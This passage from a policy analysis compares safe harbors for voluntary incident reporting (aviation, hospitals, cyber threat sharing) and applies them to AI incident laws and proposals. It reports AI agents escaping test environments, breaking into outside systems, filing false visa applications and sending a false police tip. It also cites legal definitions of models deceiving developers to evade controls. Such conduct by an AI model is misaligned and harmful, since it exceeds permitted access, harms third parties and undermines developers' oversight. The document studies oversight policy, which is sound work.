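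The meaning of "inadvertent" is somewhat unclear. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot had not broken the rules deliberately, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, decided that the conduct was not inadvertent either, so the pilot lost the waiver.

Even so, reporting has almost no downside for a pilot, because the FAA does not learn of the violation from the report. A pilot who reports to NASA is no worse off if the FAA never finds out, and better off if it does. The invented AI company's report, by contrast, would tell the authorities about a muted alarm they might never have discovered. The earlier calculation suggested that a voluntary system for near misses would need to have almost no downside for those who report, and ASRS comes close.

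The FAA can easily protect pilots who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because their greatest fear is usually losing their licence, which the FAA controls. An airline also risks damages and lost customers, and the FAA can't protect it from those. Airlines may forward copies of their employees' reports to NASA, but the FAA's waiver doesn't protect the copies in the airline's own files. The success of ASRS is therefore good evidence for protecting engineers who report, but much weaker evidence for protecting their employers.

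The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says that it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. But the waiver has existed for decades, so it can't explain why the yearly number rose from 90,100 in 2014 to 106,087 in 2023. Easier online filing and automatic copies from airlines' own programmes are more likely reasons. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying, and it fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. Nobody has run the system without the waiver, so there is no direct comparison to show how many reports the waiver adds.

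The quality of the reports is harder to judge. NASA's analysts can ask reporters what they meant, which a regulator reading an anonymous tip cannot do. But NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports, and some pilots probably file mainly to get the strip. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 hazard alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

Some alerts based on protected reports have clearly led organisations to make small fixes. After one about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. After another, the FAA agreed to correct a chart that showed aircraft circling in the wrong direction. NASA also credits ASRS with helping to shape crew training and the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments.

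It is unclear whether all this has reduced accidents. American airlines have become very safe, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. But engines, simulators, navigation and much else have also improved since ASRS began. The TWA crash led the FAA to require an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and that alarm might have prevented similar crashes even without reports to NASA. NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

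A system can collect plenty of reports and still fail to prevent an accident. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB found that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. Controllers and helicopter operators had recommended changes. The FAA did not analyse the data well enough or act in time.

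NTSB staff told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed the encounters one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to the Washington Examiner. "The pattern was missed," one of them said. They also said that employees feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. Some warnings therefore probably never reached the FAA, but thousands did, and more protection for the people filing them would not have made the agency review them together.

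### Airline disclosures and Southwest

The FAA also has a programme for companies, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, under which an airline can avoid a penalty if it reports its own violation, stops it and corrects the cause. This programme is much closer to a safe harbor for AI developers than ASRS is, and its best-documented case is discouraging.

On 14 March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 of its Boeing 737s. The FAA had ordered these inspections because part of another airline's 737 had torn off in flight in 1988. Southwest told its main FAA maintenance inspector on 15 March. The rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft, but the inspector did not insist on this and instead encouraged the airline to make a formal disclosure. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March.

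According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the aircraft made 1,451 flights in the eight days after Southwest first notified the FAA, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When the airline finally inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five of them.

Southwest had reported the violation within a day, so a prompt report doesn't guarantee a prompt repair. The formal disclosure may have made things worse, because it offered the airline freedom from penalties while the danger continued. Southwest also learned little from its disclosures, violating four safety orders a total of eight times between December 2006 and the middle of 2008.

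The Department of Transportation's inspector general blamed the FAA's lack of controls. A single inspector could both accept a disclosure and close it. The Southwest manager who ran the airline's disclosures had worked for that inspector at the FAA and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving. The FAA did not check that Southwest had fixed the underlying cause before accepting another disclosure of the same kind. After an FAA employee raised concerns about the aircraft, the agency received an anonymous complaint about him, which it never substantiated, and took him off oversight work for five months.

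The inspector general recommended that a second official review each disclosure and that inspectors verify repairs. He also recommended that inspectors who join an airline they oversaw wait about two years before representing it to the FAA. The FAA agreed to these recommendations but refused to rotate supervising inspectors. It also proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million.

The problems returned about a decade later. The Department of Transportation (2022) found that FAA officials had wrongly accepted several Southwest events, including two accidents in 2019, into a related programme for employees' reports. A committee of airline, union and FAA representatives decides which of these reports qualify. Airline and union members pushed to accept reports quickly, and sometimes delayed difficult cases until a more lenient FAA representative was available.

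In February 2018 Southwest also disclosed that it was giving pilots inaccurate figures for the weight of their aircraft and its distribution. The FAA kept accepting the airline's disclosures even though the errors continued. The inspector general counted more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds between March 2018 and July 2019. In early 2020 the FAA proposed a fine and the inspector general published an audit. From September 2020 the error rate stayed below 0.5%. The proposed fine and the audit seem to have reduced errors more than two years of disclosures did, although there were also far fewer passengers and bags to weigh in 2020.

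Both investigations followed whistleblower complaints about one airline, so they can't show how often voluntary disclosure works elsewhere. The FAA's closeness to Southwest may also have mattered more than the disclosure programme. FAA inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for following safety orders since 1999, and an inspector willing to let cracked aircraft fly might have ignored the violation even without a disclosure programme, although a safe harbor gives such an inspector a way to close the case that looks legitimate.

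### Privileged reports from hospitals

Congress tried to bring something like ASRS to medicine in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, with stronger legal protection for organisations. A hospital can send an account of how a patient was harmed to a patient safety organisation, a private or public body that analyses such accounts and advises its members. The account and the analysis are privileged, so the patient's lawyers generally can't get them in discovery, though they can still get the patient's medical records and other original documents. The Act is a fairly direct test of the kind of protection the invented AI company would want for its detailed report.

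*Patient Safety Organizations*, a 2019 report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that over half of the 600 hospitals it surveyed worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80% thought the organization's feedback had helped prevent harm, though they were judging a service they had chosen. Nearly all the hospitals that stayed out said these organizations duplicated other safety work, which suggests that fear of lawsuits was not their only reason and perhaps not the main one.

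The reports have not spread far beyond the organisations that receive them. The law also created a national database, but HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that only 3 of the 44 patient safety organisations working with hospitals contributed to it in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one patient safety organisation told investigators that it alone collects 500,000. Many of these organisations record events in a different format from the database's and see little benefit in converting them. The analyses that come back are often too general to help.

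Some hospitals also fear that the health department will punish them for what they submit to the database, although a contractor removes identifying details and the department never sees the originals. Some would not work with a patient safety organisation because they doubted that courts would uphold the privilege.

Courts have given hospitals reason to worry that their incident reports won't stay privileged. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the federal privilege to withhold the kind of incident report that state law required. The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), relying also on patients' right under the state constitution to see records of medical errors. These decisions stop hospitals from hiding records that they would have had to keep anyway. But a hospital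 that uses one report for both purposes may not know whether the report is privileged until a judge rules. The same dispute could arise under CIRCIA, which protects records created for the "sole purpose" of a report.

Some patient advocates raised the opposite concern, telling the inspector general that hospitals may send an event to a patient safety organisation just to keep it from the patient's family. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens.

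The results for patients are disappointing. The inspector general estimates that 27% of hospitalised patients on Medicare (the US health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65) suffered harm in 2008, the year patient safety organisations began work, and 25% did in 2018. These estimates don't rely on hospitals to report harm, so they can also be used to check how much of it hospitals miss. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) compares a 2012 study, in which hospitals had missed 86% of harmful events, with a 2025 study that traced the 2018 cases and found they had missed 49%.

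Hospitals therefore captured a far larger share of harm, but harm itself hardly fell. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains part of the gap by describing two problems that a privilege does not address. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer investigations led to improvements. When hospitals missed an event, staff often had not considered it harm or said that recording it was not standard practice.

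It would still be unfair to conclude that the privilege failed, because patients may have become sicker over the decade and harm might have risen without the privilege. Participating hospitals may also have improved while others got worse. There is little research on the programme's national effect. Supporters can reasonably say that the law helped individual hospitals, but not that it made American hospitals safer overall.

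### Apologies that courts can't hear

Apology laws, a narrower kind of medical protection, produced a more surprising result. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* counts 39 states, plus the District of Columbia, that have passed laws to keep a doctor's apology out of a later malpractice trial. Lawmakers hoped that doctors would speak more openly and patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

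McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) compared malpractice claims with and without an apology law in force, using every claim against 90% of the doctors in one specialty across the country. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery, but for the other doctors they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

The likely explanation is that an apology can tell patients about a mistake they hadn't noticed. A patient usually knows when an operation has gone wrong, but may have no idea that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Once the patient knows, a lawyer can prove the mistake from the medical records without mentioning the apology. Van Horn told Claims Journal (2019) that "'Sorry' is not enough" and that people sue for money.

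The study covers one specialty, and states' reasons for passing these laws may have been linked to the number of lawsuits they expected. Many of the laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so a doctor who admits fault may get no protection. The study measured lawsuits, so it does not show whether doctors apologised more often or made fewer mistakes.

The result still matters for incident reports. In the earlier calculation, barring the university from using the AI company's report cut the company's expected damages from $15 million to $6 million. That assumed a protected report would leave the university no more likely to win than if the company had said nothing. If the company has to tell the university about the intrusion, the university may look for other evidence and be more likely to sue, which would raise the company's expected damages above $6 million. This is better for injured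 people, because some of the extra lawsuits will be justified. A legislature that wants both prompt notice and voluntary reports should therefore expect its protection to be worth less to companies than the earlier calculation suggests.

### England's safe space

English law protects what people tell the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. The body can enter health service premises, demand documents and require people to answer questions, and obstructing it is an offence. Its reports focus on causes and do not assign blame, and courts generally can't use them to decide who is liable.

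In return, the investigators must keep witnesses' statements and other material they gather confidential, a protection known as the "safe space". If a nurse admits to skipping a check, the investigators may not pass her statement to her employer, her professional regulator or the patient's lawyers. They may, however, disclose what is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety. Otherwise, anyone who wants the material, including a coroner, usually has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations.

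The safe space does not cover the hospital's own records, so a patient can still ask for them. But those records may not include what the nurse said in her interview, and families may reasonably resent the state knowing more about a relative's death than they do.

This arrangement is an attractive model for AI because it combines the rival view's inspectors with protection for witnesses. There is no good measurement of its effects yet, because the body investigates only a few problems each year and many other things change how often patients come to harm. The body's independence is also in question, since a review for the government by Penny Dash recommended in July 2025 that its work move into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Even if the legal protection survived the move intact, nurses might trust it less.

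### Automated sharing of cyber threats

Under CISA 2015, the agency CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes technical information about threats between computers in a standard format. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the number of organisations taking part each year and the number of items they shared.

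| Year | Participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The law was in force throughout these years, so it can't explain the swings. In 2022 one federal agency stopped sharing because of security concerns about moving data out of its system, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It had been supplying about nine million items. In 2024 a single company joined and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) concluded that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024. The volume did rise, but much of the increase came from one source.

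More worryingly, the service's participants from outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The Homeland Security inspector general blames the agency's poor recruitment. Companies may also have moved to private sharing groups, which the same law protects, so they may not be sharing less overall.

The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the agency had made limited progress on the quality of the information, even as participation grew in 2019 and 2020. Participants who spoke to the inspector general for the 2025 review found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached replied. Readers could learn more about why a company's defences failed from one report like OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach than from ten million malicious web addresses. No study reviewed here connects the service to a fall in successful attacks.

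The law's six-week lapse in autumn 2025 should have been a good test of whether protection matters. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) repeated a former defence official's prediction that information sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". In October a senior official at the agency CISA said that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). The head of security at Health-ISAC, a sharing group for healthcare, told Infosecurity Magazine that the lapse had barely affected sharing among its members but had hurt organisations' willingness to share.

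An opinion article in CyberScoop claimed that sharing through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%, citing "preliminary data" from unnamed industry groups and federal partners, and argued that the lapse was damaging national security. Both sources had an incentive to slant their accounts, the official towards calm and the article towards alarm. Both could still be right, because when one company supplies most of the items, a 70% fall might mean only that its lawyers told it to pause for six weeks while everyone else carried on.

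There is no reliable measurement of how the lapse of CISA 2015 affected information sharing. Sharing within established groups does not seem to have collapsed as some people predicted, but the lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies may have expected a renewal. The lapse is even weaker evidence about detailed reports, which CISA 2015 never protected very well.

### What would work for AI developers

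A receiver with no power to punish is probably the easiest feature to copy. It worked for NASA and doesn't depend on having thousands of airlines. But hospitals' distrust of the national database shows that a legal barrier between the receiver and the regulator may not be enough if both belong to the same department. A receiver for AI incident reports would do better with its own staff and computers, and a rule against keeping names longer than necessary. It would also need engineers who understand AI agents, whom developers will also want to hire.

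NASA can't make anyone fix a hazard. A law could require any recipient of an alert, including a government agency, to reply within a fixed time and explain what it will do. The recipient would also have to look for patterns across reports, which the FAA failed to do in Washington.

Removing names protects AI developers much less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among 10,000 reports a month. If five frontier developers each filed four serious reports a year, readers would have only five companies to choose from when guessing who filed each of the twenty reports, and any mention of a break-in at a platform for AI models would point to OpenAI. To hide the company, the receiver might have to delete the details that make the report useful. It could wait until several companies had similar incidents and describe them together, but that could delay a warning for too long, since only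 six weeks passed between United's near miss and the TWA crash. Developers would therefore have to rely less on anonymity and more on legal limits on how others may use a report.

Anonymity could still protect employees of a large developer, which has thousands of staff. A confidential channel modelled on ASRS would let an engineer describe a muted alarm without going through the manager who ignored the warning. The company might still identify the engineer if, say, only three people knew about the alarm, so the law would also have to forbid retaliation. It would also have to let the engineer share confidential information with the body that receives the report. But the engineer mainly fears for their job, so they are easier to protect than a company that fears lawsuits in several countries.

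ASRS needs many reports to find recurring hazards, but serious AI incidents are few and differ from one another. A break-in during a hacking test and a false visa application may have little in common beyond an agent using a system it shouldn't have. England's model of compulsory investigation with protected interviews suits serious incidents better, and there are so few developers that a small team could investigate every case. Minor near misses may be common enough to count, since developers can search millions of transcripts for them, as Anthropic did.

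What happened with the FAA and Southwest is more likely to happen again when there are so few developers, because officials who oversee only five companies will know the staff well and may hope to work there. The controls the FAA lacked would therefore be worth having from the start, especially a second official to review each disclosure and a check that the company has stopped the dangerous activity before it gets any leniency.

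Finally, a government should count incidents independently before it introduces a safe harbor, as the health inspector general did for harm to patients. Auditors could search a random sample of each developer's transcripts and compare the incidents they found with those the company had reported. If they found 50 incidents and the company had reported 10 of them, its reporting rate would be one fifth. If that rate rose to half after the law changed, but stayed at one fifth among companies that already had a duty to report and got no new protection, that would be much better evidence that protection increased reporting than any count of reports. The comparison would be rough with only a handful of developers, and an agent that had hidden its actions might fool the auditors too.

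## What AI incident laws and proposals offer those who report

The AI incident laws now in force or about to take effect require developers to report disasters, but give them very little protection when they do. Most other incidents, including nearly all near misses, fall outside these laws, so companies can choose whether to report them. Since October 2026, the US government has tried to get companies to report more of these incidents, first by demanding reports and then by offering leniency.

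### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

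- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

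A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The invented AI company whose agent corrupted a university laboratory's measurements would not have to report the incident. The agent injured nobody, the measurements were worth far less than a billion dollars, and the agent got out through an open update service without deceiving anyone. A near miss can qualify only if the model deceived its developer and the danger was catastrophic in scale. California officials likewise decided that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported to them.

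A company that does have to report an incident under SB 53 needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Even after a disaster, it would not have to mention details such as a muted alarm or a manager's decision to put off a repair.

In return, the company's report is exempt from California's public-records law, although the Office of Emergency Services may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. SB 53 does not stop a claimant from obtaining the report or the attorney general from using it. It does excuse developers for inaccurate statements about catastrophic risk that they made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, which helps a company whose first account turns out to be wrong.

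California's fine for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the earlier calculation, a company without legal protection was better off staying silent unless the penalty for hiding an incident exceeded $105 million. California's fine would therefore have little influence on a company that cared only about money, though the company might worry about the publicity.

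New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, which has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered many more incidents. It included cases of a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state later amended the law to bring its definitions close to California's, so the two states cover roughly the same short list of events, but New York's deadline is shorter.

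Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January and follows the same model. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first among the states. Audits could encourage reporting more than a shorter deadline would. If auditors read a company's internal incident records as well as checking its safety procedures, the company has less reason to expect an unreported incident to stay hidden. An audit that only checks whether the company has the right written policies would not have this effect.

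Short deadlines also do little to speed up reports of incidents that nobody has noticed. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police complained about the roughly two-month delay. California counts its deadline from when the developer discovers an incident, so Anthropic would probably have met it if the law had covered false tips.

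California still has choices to make about how its law works. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that these choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One is whether to let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. The Office of Emergency Services may allow this if it finds the federal standard at least roughly as strict, even if that standard is only a guidance document. A better federal system could therefore replace California's without a new state law, but a developer that failed to follow the federal standard would then be violating California's law too.

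### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
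- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition covers much more than California's, because it applies even if only one person is injured and the model contributed only indirectly. The invented company might have to report the lost measurements as serious harm to property. It would not have to report the same intrusion if the agent had done no damage, so the EU also leaves most near misses to voluntary reporting.

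The Act says little about the deadlines for reports or their content. The code of practice sets both, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. It must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include a root cause analysis and any patterns the company has noticed that are connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The AI Office therefore hears about near misses mainly when a company reports a serious incident connected to them. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has the Act's general duty to report but not these deadlines.

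The EU requires a detailed report but offers the company little in return beyond confidentiality. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but the AI Office can use the report to open an investigation. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For most other violations of the Act, the authority setting a fine must consider whether the company itself reported the violation. The article on fines for general-purpose models does not mention self-reporting, though it requires the Commission to take account of commitments under a code of practice. The Commission could still be lenient towards a company that reports its own violation, but the company can't rely on that.

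The Act does contain a safe harbor for companies that test AI systems in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial run by a national authority. If they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, they cannot be fined under the Act for violations during the trial, but they still have to pay for any damage they cause to others. Kaplow and Shavell's model would support separating public penalties from private claims in this way, and a legislature could extend this arrangement to companies that report promptly.

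Companies may report incidents even when it is unclear whether the law requires them to. GovAI notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, even though lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing. The risk of a fine of 3% of turnover gives companies a good reason to report when they are unsure.

### Voluntary federal standards

In October 2026 the White House demanded immediate disclosure but provided no form, deadline or address for reports. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A few days later the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a reporting process.

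The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA jointly published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. As Hoefer describes them, these practices define incidents much more broadly than any of the laws do. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine the limits or oversight its operator put in place. It counts whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies can report both to the three agencies.

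The invented company's intrusion is clearly a control incident, and Anthropic's visa applications probably were too. The definition's main exclusion is for agents acting on a hostile outsider's instructions, so EchoLeak, the flaw that let an emailed message extract data from Microsoft's assistant, would be a conventional cybersecurity problem.

The practices also cover nearly everything a detailed report needs. Under them, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. This is good advice, but following it means creating the documents that the breach lawyers told their clients not to write, and a voluntary practice gives those documents no legal protection. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted at the end of November that companies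 still decided how, when and what to report.

### The November advice and the December memorandum

*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) relays the administration's account to Reuters of the task force's 12 November meeting. Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks and weaknesses without fearing legal consequences. In this account, the legal protection under discussion was for organisations that might be attacked, not for AI developers.

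According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The officials reportedly said the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

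Emergent's article is weak evidence for something that would matter a great deal to AI developers. The company sells software for building apps, and the article dates the meeting to both a Thursday and 14 November, which was a Saturday. But a presidential memorandum three weeks later included the 12-month period, so the advice seems real, and the main doubt is whom it was meant to cover.

The memorandum, dated 7 December, tells agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to encourage "voluntary and proactive information sharing", as Geller quotes it. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that it covers incidents companies have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies are to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can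 bring, but companies remain responsible for fixing what they report.

*美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean news article that also draws on Bloomberg, describes protection for people and companies that report voluntarily for the purpose of repair and prevention. This is close to the definition of good faith used throughout this discussion. In Stan's account, agencies spend the 12 months encouraging reports, whereas in the Korean article they have that time to prepare their measures. If the Korean article is right, a company that reports in January 2027 may do so before any agency has decided how to treat it.

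### What a memorandum can and cannot change

A president can tell federal agencies how to use the discretion they already have. Many agencies can choose which violations to pursue and how large a fine to seek, so an agency could adopt a policy like the EPA's audit policy and reduce fines for violations that are reported promptly. It could also promise not to base an enforcement action on a voluntary report, and to keep reports private. Putting the promise of privacy in writing makes it easier to withhold the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

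More agencies will probably follow the memorandum than would have a few years ago, because a Supreme Court decision in mid-2026 ended legal protection against dismissal for officials at many independent agencies. Commissions such as the FTC and the SEC, which used to have some freedom to ignore the White House on enforcement, now have good reason to comply.

None of this would prevent the university from suing. A memorandum can't change the rules of discovery, exclude a report from a federal or state court, create a privilege or cancel a claim for damages. It doesn't bind European or Australian regulators, or state attorneys general, so California could still fine a developer that failed to file a report under SB 53. As the earlier calculation showed, leniency from regulators is not enough on its own to make reporting cheaper than silence, so the invented company would still have a financial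 reason not to report even if every agency did all that the memorandum allows.

The promise also may not last, because a president can withdraw a memorandum at any time, and these documents normally state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil fine, so a company that reports an incident in 2027 could face enforcement under the next president based on what it volunteered under this one. A court might have some sympathy for a company that relied on the promise, but informal promises are difficult to enforce against the government. An agency could make the protection more durable by adopting it as a formal regulation. A later administration would have to give reasons for repealing the regulation, and the process usually takes more than a few months.

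It is less clear whether the memorandum covers incidents caused by a developer's own model. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, addressed his statement about the memorandum to "the owners and operators of our nation's critical infrastructure and other sectors", according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026). The article presents the memorandum as a stopgap in case Congress fails to renew CISA 2015, a law that is also mainly for companies describing attacks on themselves.

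"Other sectors" could include AI developers, and the quoted text does not require the reporter to be the victim. An open update service in a test environment is a cybersecurity vulnerability, and an agent's break-in at a university is a cybersecurity incident. The invented company could therefore reasonably argue that its report qualifies. Anthropic would find that harder to argue for the visa applications or the false police tip, because neither involved hacking. An agency could settle the question by adopting the definition of a control incident that NIST and the other two agencies published in October.

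Limiting protection to voluntary reports creates another problem. A report required by law isn't voluntary, so the most serious incidents would get the least protection. This problem is hard to see for now because the narrow state laws leave almost all reporting voluntary. If states adopted a wider duty that included near misses, developers would lose federal leniency for each kind of incident the duty added. The EPA's policy has the same flaw because it makes voluntary discovery a condition. CIRCIA avoids it by protecting the reports it requires.

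An agency could partly solve this by treating anything a company reports beyond what the law requires as voluntary. SB 53 requires a few sentences, so the rest of a detailed report, including the muted alarm and the engineer's warning, would count as voluntary.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier, and would shorten the deadline for developers to report an incident from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours. It had not become law by early December.

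The bill's definition of a critical safety incident has four triggers, like California's, but three of them require no harm. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model that deceived the developer to get around its controls, or a loss of control over a model. On a natural reading, an agent that escapes from a test environment is out of its developer's control, so the invented company would have to report the escape within three days, even if the agent had damaged nothing. The bill would be the first American law to require reports of many near misses.

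The FRONTIER Act is much weaker on what happens once an incident must be reported. Companies would send reports through a confidential channel to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A report would need to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, though later regulations may add more. The under secretary would have no power to demand documents and no dedicated budget. The bill would therefore create a reporting duty without the inspectors that supporters of the rival view want.

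The confidential channel doesn't by itself keep the company's copy of a report out of discovery. The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This gives companies a new reason to be careful about what they write, because a frank report could supply the evidence for a suspension. Few incidents would come close to posing such a risk, but a developer whose revenue depends on one model would probably fear a suspension more than any fine mentioned so far.

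Employees could also use the confidential channel. The discussion draft strongly protected whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act contains no protection for them, so an engineer who told the government about a muted alarm could lose their job for it. This omission is strange, because the earlier evidence from aviation suggests that engineers are easier to protect than companies.

The bill would also replace state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Companies would have one form to file instead of several. But the bill does not make ending the state duties conditional on the federal duty surviving. If a court struck down the federal reporting duty, for example on free speech grounds, developers might have no duty to report to anyone.

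In June, Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed letting companies exchange information about AI security risks without violating antitrust law (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Companies could also agree to delay a model's release or limit its training if they first gave written notice to the Attorney General and the FTC. It is unclear whether the House voted on the amendment.

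The amendment covers more kinds of danger than SB 53 does. It applies to an AI system's potential to cause certain kinds of harm, so it includes near misses. One listed risk is that a system substantially reduces its developer's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down, which describes the invented company's agent fairly well.

The amendment's exemption gives companies limited protection. It is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. "Exclusively" means that no more than an insubstantial part of the use can be for anything else. A company that receives information must have internal controls to stop its staff from using it for other purposes. Companies also lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC determines that they are not acting in good faith, and the amendment does not require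 a court to agree first.

Those conditions are sensible for an agreement to delay a product, since competitors could use safety as an excuse to collude. They seem excessive for a warning about an open update service. Antitrust law was also among the weakest reasons for withholding incident reports, and the amendment would not change the invented company's fine, damages or lost business. Its more important effect would be to let developers agree to slow down.

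### The developers' own agreement

Developers already have a private channel. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share information about risks to national security and public safety. The Future of Life Institute lists its three categories:

- flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI
- threats involving unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them
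- worrying capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

In November 2025 the institute found that it was unclear how companies were using the agreement.

An open update service and a muted alarm would probably fall into the first category, but an agent that files a visa application by mistake fits none of the categories well. The agreement predates the incidents of 2026, and its categories mostly describe what people might do to a model or with one. The Frontier Model Forum has since listed loss of control among the risks its May 2026 brief on information sharing was meant to address, so members may now interpret the categories more broadly.

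The public doesn't know whether OpenAI used the agreement to warn other members when its agents first reached the internet in May. If it didn't, it behaved as the model by Gordon and colleagues predicts, but if it did, the channel works better than outsiders can see. Either way, a contract between companies does not bind a claimant or a regulator, so the university could request a detailed report that a member wrote for its competitors.

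The table compares what each of these measures offers a company that reports.

| Measure | Protection for the reporter | Main exposure left |
|---|---|---|
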